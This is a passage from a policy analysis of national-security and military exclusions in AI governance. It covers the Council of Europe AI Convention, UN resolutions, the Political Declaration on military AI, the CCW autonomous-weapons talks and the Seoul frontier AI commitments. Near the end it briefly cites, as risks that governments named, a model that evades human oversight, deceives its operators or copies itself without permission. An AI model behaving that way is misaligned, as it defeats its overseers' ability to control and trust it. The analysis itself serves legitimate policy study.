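Suppose a security service uses AI to sort through journalists' messages and violates their right to privacy. Under option A, the exemption would no longer have covered that activity, so the government would also have had to meet the Convention's requirements, such as keeping records and offering a way to complain. Under the final text, the government has still violated human-rights law, but it can argue that the Convention does not apply.

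Another party could reply that the understanding was part of the agreement, so a state that ignores it can't rely on the exemption. This reading is possible, but the drafting history counts against it. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows interpreters to consult a treaty's preparatory work, and the published drafts show that the negotiators considered a conditional "if" and dropped it.

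A smaller change is that option A required respect for "democratic institutions and processes", while Article 3(2) refers only to the party's own. A government that used AI to manipulate an election abroad would arguably have failed option A's condition. Under the final wording, an objection to that manipulation would have to rest on other international law.

Not every choice favoured the security agencies. The drafters left out the words "it determines", which appeared in option B, so the Convention does not expressly make each government the sole judge of its own claim. Other parties may therefore question whether an activity really relates to national security, although they cannot take the question to a court.

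### What the explanatory report adds

Paragraph 32 of the explanatory report gives a stricter reading of Article 3(2) than the wording alone suggests. On this reading, the exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system remains under the Convention when someone uses it for another purpose. Ordinary law enforcement also remains covered, including action against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake.

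Under the same paragraph, security activities that interfere with human rights comply with international law only if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the rights and, where the relevant treaties so require, are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. This is close to the proportionality test that option C would have put in the Convention itself, but here the test comes from other treaties and applies only to the states that have joined them.

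For members of the Council of Europe, those treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court. The United States, by contrast, has ratified only one of the four human-rights treaties that paragraph 32 gives as examples, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its conduct abroad, where much intelligence work takes place. So under the same "understanding", Norway has more obligations to meet than the United States does.

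Paragraph 32 also confirms that the clause, like the AI Act's exclusion, applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the work, so it covers private contractors.

The explanatory report cannot make up for vague wording in the treaty. Its introduction states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, although it may help readers understand the treaty. Stoyanova considers it a supplementary means of interpretation, or part of the context for reading the articles. A government that wanted a wider reading could argue that the words of Article 3(2) take precedence over the report. The limit on policing is also supposed to restrict what counts as national security, but it depends on that same term, which is undefined. A police investigation into a planned bombing is law enforcement, but a government could easily claim that national security is at stake.

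### Research on systems not yet in use

Article 3(3) separately excludes research and development. The Convention "shall not apply" to such work on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion applies to every party, whereas Article 3(2) gives each party a choice.

The Convention does not apply when a laboratory trains an experimental face-recognition model on artificial images. It applies if the laboratory tests the model on passengers in a railway station, because the test could interfere with their privacy. If an intelligence service runs the same test to protect national security, Article 3(2) lets the government choose not to apply the Convention.

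The research exclusion is partly temporary. According to the explanatory report, systems that later become available for use must in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". Article 3(3) also leaves intact a provision calling on parties to enable controlled environments for testing AI under official supervision, and another on exchanging information about risks that arise in research.

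Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that the exclusion prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. The later duty only partly answers this objection, since correcting a design may be expensive once the system is finished. It is also unclear when a system becomes "available for use", because the article does not specify to whom it must be available. A company or an agency might use a powerful model internally for months before anyone else has access to it.

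The research exclusion is hard to explain as a concession to reluctant outsiders. All three general options for the treaty's scope in the December 2023 draft protected research in some way, although an alternative wording under one of them would have expressly covered some research. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, also wanted allowances for research.

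### The parallel dispute over companies

The best evidence that states traded scope for participation comes from the dispute over private companies. Stoyanova reports that the first draft applied to AI activities whether they were public or private. By June 2023 the United States was leading a push to exclude companies, according to a Euractiv article reposted as *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*. The draft published the following month no longer regulated companies directly.

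The dispute nearly ended the talks. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign. Of the five, only the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse during the final week of negotiations.

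The compromise was the declaration system, which lets each party choose between applying the treaty directly to companies and taking other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that without this flexibility the United States might have left the talks, and that this risk led the EU in particular to give way. It traces the American position to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which it describes as covering only federal agencies.

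The treaty's treatment of companies was a compromise between those who wanted to exclude them and those who wanted to include them. Every party must still address the risks that companies create, declare how it will do so, and report on its progress. Ævarsdóttir describes the reporting duty as part of the compromise. Under the explanatory report, parties that choose other measures are expected to develop their approach over time.

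The EU and the United States do not appear to have disagreed on the central question of whether to exclude national-security work at all. Digital Watch reported that the Commission, while it opposed the American proposal on companies, supported an exclusion for AI developed exclusively for national security and defence. Babická and Giacomin also report that the Commission lobbied for such an exclusion to match the AI Act, where EU governments had already insisted on one.

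Ævarsdóttir points out that the security exemption, unlike the arrangement for companies, carries no reporting duty. A party also does not have to declare that it is using Article 3(2). If European governments had reluctantly conceded the exemption to Washington, they would probably have asked for something in return, as they did over companies. The main negotiating powers more likely wanted an exclusion for their own reasons.

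They did disagree about how broad the exemption should be. They would not otherwise have needed four options, and ANSA still listed the exemption among the unresolved issues in late February 2024. The Commission's reported position was also narrower than the final text in one respect, since the word "exclusively" would have excluded systems built for mixed purposes from the exemption. Some governments must have wanted a broader exemption, and bargaining may explain the difference. But the public record does not identify those governments, and they could have been American, British or French.

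### What the concession bought

The clause was part of a package that attracted signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom signed on 5 September 2024, the first day possible, and that Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. These are the five states that had reportedly threatened to stay out. Uruguay signed in September 2025. The other six observer states had not signed by late October 2026, although the same exclusion was available to them.

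None of these signatories, including the United States, had ratified by then. The US delay alone does not show whether it will ratify. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, after the Senate approved it, but it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which it signed in 1977.

American policy has changed since the United States signed the Convention. Under President Biden, the State Department praised the Convention as a baseline for governments' use of AI that respects human rights. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. At a summit in Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios,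 the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

Vance and Kratsios were speaking about international AI rules in general, not about the Convention. But in January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. A government leaving that body is unlikely to ratify the Convention soon. As far as the treaty database shows, the United States has not formally withdrawn its signature, so a later administration could still pursue ratification.

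Defenders of the compromise can fairly say that the negotiators, who finished in March 2024, could not have known who would win the American election that November. The negotiators should be judged by the choice they faced then, between a treaty the Biden administration would sign and one it might not.

Even so, the exclusion is more durable than the American participation it was exchanged for. Every party can use the exclusion, and removing it would take a formal amendment, whereas American participation depends on each new administration. So far the only party to have ratified is the EU, which wanted a security exclusion for itself. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the Convention's effectiveness, but sees promise in its openness to countries around the world. If few countries outside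 Europe ratify, that promise will go unrealized while the exemptions remain.

### Whether option C would have kept the same signatories

The bargaining argument requires both that the United States was reluctant and that a narrower clause would have driven away states that Article 3(2) kept. Option C is the best test of this because it was already in the December 2023 draft.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe tried to revive part of option C. Ævarsdóttir was willing to accept a conditional opt-out for companies, but not a complete exemption for national security, and proposed a new clause based partly on that option. The Assembly took up the proposal in its opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), adopted on 18 April. The clause would have let a party restrict the Convention's provisions where AI activities were "necessary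 to protect its national security or national defence interests", provided that they complied with international law and respected the party's democratic institutions.

This version also contained concessions. It dropped "essential", as the final treaty does, and gave defence the same flexible treatment instead of excluding it entirely. A month later the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Convention with Article 3(2) unchanged. The governments may have objected to the clause, or feared that reopening one compromise would undo the others. The second concern was why Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the text on companies.

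The reluctant states could probably have accepted option C. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom have all ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows governments to restrict freedom of expression and assembly for national security only where this is necessary. Under option C, they would have applied a familiar kind of test to their use of AI. The Convention also has no court, so each government would have made the first assessment itself, and other parties could have challenged it only through discussion and negotiation.

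The objection is that option C would have changed the agencies' daily work. The Convention's duties on documentation, complaints, risk assessment and oversight would have applied to intelligence services unless the government could justify an exception. Officials would have had to examine secret programmes provision by provision, and some would have worried about what a report to other parties might reveal. A government can accept a general human-rights test and still refuse new procedures, and the Biden administration might well have done so.

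Option C would also have been awkward for the EU, which intended to carry out the Convention through the AI Act. The EU would have joined a treaty that covered security work by default, with no law of its own to apply to that work. It could have asked the member states to join alongside it, but each would then have had to accept international duties for its own intelligence service. With a narrower clause, the treaty might therefore have lost its European support as well as its American signature.

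The negotiators could have accommodated reluctant governments individually. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, in which campaigners suggested that the United States seek an exception from provisions that conflicted with its law, instead of asking every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". The Convention bans reservations, the usual way to make such exceptions, but the drafters wrote that ban themselves, and they used the declaration system as a substitute when dealing with companies.

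They could have used the same system for national security. The Convention would have applied to security work unless a party declared otherwise, and each party that opted out would have reported in general terms on the safeguards it used instead. The United States could have signed and left its agencies as free as they are under Article 3(2). The EU could have signed by declaring that national security was the responsibility of its member states. The remaining drawback would have been that a government had to announce publicly that it was keeping its intelligence services outside the treaty.

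## The case that military AI belongs in separate talks

The arguments over Article 3(2) of the Convention concerned national security, but the drafters had also excluded national defence from the first draft onwards. Defenders of that choice also argue that the body of law and diplomatic forums that already exist for military AI suit it better than general AI rules would. Recital 24 of the AI Act reflects the same idea in favouring international law for military activities.

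The legal part of the argument is strong for AI used in warfare. International humanitarian law requires commanders to attack only military targets, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. General AI rules contain nothing comparable, and some of their duties would make little sense in battle. For example, under the Framework Convention, people should receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made about them, but no army will give that information to an enemy officer its software has selected as a target.

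The military forums also include countries that have not signed the Framework Convention. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have all joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Of these five, only the United States and Israel have signed the Framework Convention.

Separation may help the civilian talks too, since governments that would never discuss their targeting software in public can still agree on rules for AI in hospitals and schools. But this argument holds only if the military talks also produce results.

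### Civilian-only texts at the United Nations

The United Nations has adopted this division of labour almost completely. In the 2026 edition of the SIPRI yearbook chapter, Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin describe "a clear separation" at the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI.

The UN General Assembly addressed civilian AI first. In March 2024 it adopted resolution 78/265, a US-proposed text on AI and sustainable development. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines the systems in its title as those "in the non-military domain". No state asked for a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

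The definition applies only to the full phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Paragraph 5 omits the three adjectives when it calls on states to stop using "artificial intelligence systems" that cannot operate in compliance with human-rights law. A lawyer could therefore argue that this paragraph also applies to armed forces, though many of the governments that accepted the definition would probably disagree.

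The resolution's "non-military" limit also excludes less than the AI Act does, because the resolution has no separate exception for national security. Read literally, the resolution covers civilian intelligence services, but it is a recommendation, so it places no duty on them.

In August 2025 the Assembly applied the same limit to two new bodies. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI once a year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others meet for up to two days a year. Successive drafts of the resolution show the limit becoming stricter:

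- In the UN General Assembly's second revised draft, from June 2025, "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the two bodies.
- In the UN General Assembly's third revised draft, the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.
- In the UN General Assembly's fourth revised draft, dated 17 July, the limit extends to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final text kept this wording.

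The drafts do not identify who asked for the changes. The last change is hard to justify by the special character of the law of war, because the panel cannot make rules. Its reports have to be "non-prescriptive", so a chapter on the error rates of targeting software would not have restricted any army. The change could be defended as a concession to major powers that would otherwise have refused to support the panel, but it did not secure American support. The United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council in September 2025 and stayed away from its launch the next day.

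The UN General Assembly did not take up military AI in general until 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. When the Assembly left military AI out of resolution 78/265, its resolution on civilian AI, it had a resolution on autonomous weapons from December 2023 but nothing on other military uses of AI. On 24 December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which in turn "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

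Resolution 79/239 also complicates the legal argument, because it affirms that human-rights law, as well as the law of war, applies to military AI throughout a system's life. If so, a human-rights treaty on AI would have had some place in the military field.

### The scope of China's new organisation

China has made the same distinction. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China proposed the organisation and will host it. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the other founders.

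The agreement's limit to civilian AI is easy to miss. Article 3, on WAICO's functions, states it expressly, but the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) notes that Article 2, on WAICO's purposes, does not include it. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

Russia has also accepted the division. Its draft resolution on AI governance left out military uses, as the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). A General Assembly committee approved the draft on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected, and the dispute was about the UN's role in civilian AI, so leaving out the military is evidently not enough to produce agreement on everything else.

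The United States, China and Russia have all put forward texts that cover only civilian AI, though they agree on little else in AI governance. Their agreement is consistent with the view that military AI needs specialists, but equally consistent with a shared wish to keep armed forces free of new rules. Looking at what the three countries have supported in the military talks is the way to tell which explanation is right.

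### The Declaration's ten measures

The Political Declaration on military AI is the most developed text the separate track has produced. Its definitions are deliberately loose. In the U.S. State Department's final text, AI "may be understood" as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Autonomy is "a spectrum" and involves a system that operates without further human intervention once activated. The text does not define "military AI capabilities" or "military organizations".

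The ten measures, lettered A to J, are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose an army wants to buy software that recommends targets. Under the Declaration:

- The army should already have adopted the Declaration's principles (A), and should take steps such as a legal review to ensure that it will use the software lawfully (B).
- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of the software, because its consequences are serious (C).
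- The developers should try to minimise unintended bias (D), and everyone involved should take appropriate care (E).
- Defence staff should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation (F).
- Operators should have enough training to understand the software's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily (G).
- The software should have an explicit, well-defined use (H), and the army should test it for that use throughout its life (I).
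- There should be safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch the software off when it behaves unexpectedly (J).

These are sensible engineering and management practices, and an army that followed all of them would probably make fewer mistakes. Measure H could be demanding for general-purpose models, because they have no single intended function. But nearly every measure contains a word such as "appropriate" or "relevant", and each state decides what the word requires. Steene and Jenks also note that measure C covers the development and deployment of a system, but not its use. For the decision to attack, the Declaration relies on legal compliance, care and training.

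Endorsing states make six further promises, worded with "will" instead of "should". They will carry out the measures, make their commitment public, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures, and encourage other states to join. The most important promise for outsiders is to "release appropriate information" about how states are carrying out the measures. The Declaration sets no deadline or format for this information and names nobody to receive or compare it.

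The Declaration is not legally binding, and it also lacks the usual tools of arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, limited the number of deployed nuclear warheads and gave each side a right to inspect the other's bases. The Declaration has no inspections, and endorsers do not have to reveal how many AI systems they have, what the systems do or how much computing power they use. Steene and Jenks explain that the auditing in measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment examine a system.

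### From February to November 2023

The United States published two versions of the Declaration. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve points of the February version. Most of the changes between that version and the final one weakened the text.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Not mentioned |
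| Legality | "Effective steps" to ensure that forces use AI only lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Human judgment | Care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Care |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | Armed forces adopt and implement them; states separately promise "appropriate information" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documents | Auditable by the state's own defence staff |
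| Switching off | Designers build in the ability to deactivate a system | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply to exports | Not mentioned |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Training should reduce the risk |

The nuclear passage was the most specific commitment in the February text. It called for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it covered the analysis that reaches a president as well as the launch order. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated it as a central part of the American proposal. The passage had been removed by November, and the final text does not explain why.

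One plausible explanation is that the passage put off states that reject nuclear weapons, because it referred to "sovereign decisions" to use them. Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, all endorsed the Declaration after the passage was removed. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. American and Chinese leaders have since addressed human control of nuclear weapons in their own statements.

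The revision seems to have made the text easier to support. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law that October, reported that no endorsing states had yet been announced, but a few weeks later there were dozens. Like the Convention's drafters, Washington accepted weaker wording in return for support from more states.

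Critics had found even the stronger version inadequate. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks. The campaign wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and feared that a voluntary text would draw support away from one. The United States argued that existing law already regulates military AI, so armed forces mainly need good practice in applying it, and that non-binding guidance is more flexible. An American official at the Hague summit in February 2023 called this approach "responsible speed".

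### Who endorsed it, and what followed

By the first meeting of endorsing states, in March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The meeting had 161 participants from 60 countries. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair the three working groups. The process stopped in 2025.

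Some reports wrongly include China among the Declaration's endorsers, although it is not on the U.S. State Department's list. The mistake probably arose because the United States announced the Declaration at the Hague summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first in a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Participants at the summit issued a separate "call to action". According to the American Society of International Law note, 57 governments supported that call, including China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

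The call to action was milder than the Declaration. It committed governments to continue the discussion and invited them to write national strategies.

### The 2026 summit and American policy

The third REAIM summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 supported the final document on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More joined later, and the Spanish foreign ministry's list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 45 countries, among them France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

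Forty-five governments signed, down from more than 50 in The Hague and more than 60 in Seoul in 2024. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40 when it wrote about the summit and noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China had signed. RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign.

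The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and risk assessments. Although the document is voluntary and written for armed forces, governments still added an exception for national security. It encourages signatories to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security", Dawn reported.

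The American absence was part of a wider change. In 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. On 1 December 2025 it voted against the next one, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. The same day, it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The SIPRI paper attributes the American shift on autonomous weapons to the new administration, greater international tension and objections to the text, among other factors. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called on the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces".

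China's position has been less clear. It abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons but did not vote against or abstain on the one on military AI.

### The UN's first consultations

The second of those resolutions, 80/58, led to the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. The subject was still new to most governments during the preparations. Only 31 member states sent their views for UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), whereas 73 had contributed to a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Guterres used the 2025 report to call for a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

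Governments, researchers and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). One of the meeting's main examples was the US military's use of the Maven Smart System, a program that helps to identify targets, during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April.

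Participants worried that such systems leave commanders less time to think and might cause wars to escalate by accident. They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They did not agree on any of these responses, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Most agreed that more consultations would be useful.

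The meeting had no power to negotiate. Under its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, the disarmament office was to send a factual summary to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) see a chance to merge the many existing initiatives into one permanent UN forum, but they expect difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. A single forum would at least make it harder for a government to answer every proposal by pointing to talks elsewhere.

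### The November 2026 review conference

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, were the best hope for binding rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, since 2017 in a group of government experts. The group's latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

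The experts made progress on substance. They largely supported a two-part approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict the others. By 2025 most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already implies such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance that the law does not require. In September 2025, 42 member states declared they were ready to negotiate.

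The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A dozen states wanted the protocol within a year.

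The proposal was weakened as the week went on. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the majority stopped insisting on a protocol and offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

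A mandate to "negotiate" commits governments to bargain over a text they may later have to sign. A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument is weaker, because states can work on it for years without accepting that it should bind anyone, and the consensus rule lets any of them block it at the end.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the account supports the charge more clearly against Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States, by this account, helped weaken the text earlier in the week. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and some of the account relies on corridor talk, but the final wording is consistent with it.

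Supporters of a treaty could now turn to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The 164 votes for the resolution of December 2025 suggest that they could find enough countries. They would probably have to proceed without Russia and the United States, as the landmine treaty's supporters did. They would also lose the main advantage of the CCW, whose members include the military powers.

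### What the military talks leave uncovered

Even a strong protocol would have dealt with only part of military AI. The CCW talks cover weapons that attack without further human intervention, and in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to delete it because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. Whether or not the word stays, the protocol would not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer who approves each attack. The Political Declaration covers such programs, as does an informal UN discussion that has not yet produced a text.

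Defenders of separate talks can answer that, in the meantime, international humanitarian law binds every state in an armed conflict, whatever software its forces use. They can also argue that Russia and the United States would have resisted binding military rules in any forum, so the result in Geneva does not prove that a general AI treaty would have done better. Both points are fair, but if the lack of new rules is due to the military powers' resistance, as the second implies, the choice of forum matters much less than they suggest.

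Governments also separate military and civilian AI less consistently when they promote the technology. In October 2025 the European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which made defence one of 11 priority sectors for AI. The SIPRI paper describes this as a departure from the EU's traditional separation of the two. The strategy left the AI Act's exclusion for defence unchanged.

The argument for separate talks hardly applies to intelligence services. Most intelligence work takes place outside armed conflict, so the law of war does not govern it. The CCW, the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration were not set up to address a civilian service using AI to search the messages of its own country's citizens in peacetime. The existence of military forums can therefore help justify the Convention's exclusion of national defence in Article 3(4), but it offers almost no support for the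 national-security exemption in Article 3(2).

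## The case for placing duties on companies

Separate military talks do little to justify leaving out intelligence services, but another defence of the exclusions covers both military and intelligence work. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and governments mostly buy it from them. Rules that apply to developers take effect before a model reaches any customer, including an army or an intelligence service, and no outsider has to examine a secret programme.

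The British government's science office supported the factual part of this argument in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that is not a statement of government policy. The office found that a few private organisations dominated the market. It expected frontier development to stay with companies that had enough money, skills, data and computing power, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. When the paper discusses who might build such models, it compares these companies with universities, start-ups and open-source developers, but does not consider governments.

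Starting with developers is also practical because some safety work can only happen where a company trains a model, such as testing the model during training or stopping thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A ministry that buys the finished product cannot do this work afterwards.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models puts part of the idea into law. The Seoul commitments are a voluntary version with a wider geographical reach, since they include Chinese and Emirati developers.

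### What the companies promised at Seoul

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define by a model's capabilities, regardless of its customer or purpose. They therefore cover a general-purpose model that a company builds for an army if it is among the most capable in existence, but not a narrow program that only picks out targets, however dangerous. The plans for Bletchley had been slightly wider, since they included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

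Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. In AGORA's copy of the text, the first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. The second is that they are accountable, which mostly means assigning responsibilities and resources inside the company. The third is that they are suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments.

The first outcome contains most of the substance. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a nerve agent:

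1. The company assesses the risk throughout the model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and monitors how close the model is to it.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, for example, or guard the weights more closely.
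4. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The company also promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The promise to halt is the strongest part of the text. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report prepared for the summits, welcomed it in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, but added that the voluntary promises would need to be accompanied by regulation. However, the company sets the threshold, oversees the tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It must explain how it chose the threshold, and outsiders should in principle be able to tell whether a model has crossed it, but nobody outside the company can order a halt. The company may also change its approach if it publishes its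 reasons.

Companies need to involve their home governments only "as appropriate", whether as testers, advisers or recipients of confidential information. The text does not oblige governments to act on what they learn or to apply the same thresholds to their own models.

One sentence connects the companies' promises to the obligations of states: thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A company in a country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, should take that treaty into account. But the sentence adds little where an agreement has a national-security exclusion, because a company can align its thresholds with the agreement and still supply AI for the excluded uses.

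### What the governments agreed for themselves

The governments at Seoul adopted their own texts, which the Australian government has republished. The leaders added an annex on safety science to the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed to a longer statement on 22 May 2024. None of these texts mentions military AI.

The ministers recognised a role in setting frameworks for the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models or systems". The companies' commitments contain no such limit. A model that an intelligence service trained for its own use would be neither commercially nor publicly available, so the ministers' wording does not cover it. It is less clear whether the wording covers a model that a company sells to a single ministry under a secret contract, because the model has been sold but is not available to other buyers.

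The leaders used a similar phrase, "commercially and publicly available", when they praised the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Because this phrase uses "and" instead of "or", it arguably excludes the secret contract as well. These qualifiers are the closest the Seoul texts come to a national-security exclusion, and they are easy to miss because they describe products without mentioning security.

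The ministers did not use the qualifier consistently. In the next sentence of their statement, they recognised a growing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. That sentence could cover a state's own models. However, the ministers probably did not intend to open their defence laboratories to outside evaluators, and recognising a role in promoting evaluations does not commit them to undergoing one.

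One of the ministers' two examples of severe risk also covers only models that help "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out similar help to a government's weapons programme, although the treaties that the ministers cite in the same paragraph prohibit such programmes. Their other example, a model that evades human oversight, would include a military model that deceived its operators or copied itself without permission.

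Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, summarised the two sets of promises in a UK government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The companies promised to limit their own conduct, while the countries promised to define when other people's models are dangerous.

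The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no shared thresholds.

### Whether the summits excluded military AI

The British government's main documents on the Bletchley and Seoul summits contain no explicit exclusion of military AI, although the summits are commonly said to have excluded it. The documents describe the subject in a way that leaves military AI out, and they give reasons for omitting other topics.

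The scope paper for Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on two risks, loss of control over advanced systems and misuse. On misuse, it referred to the need to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". It left disinformation, bias and job losses mainly to existing international and national processes, because the summit was meant to complement that work without duplicating it. It did not include military AI among the summit's priorities or among the subjects left to others.

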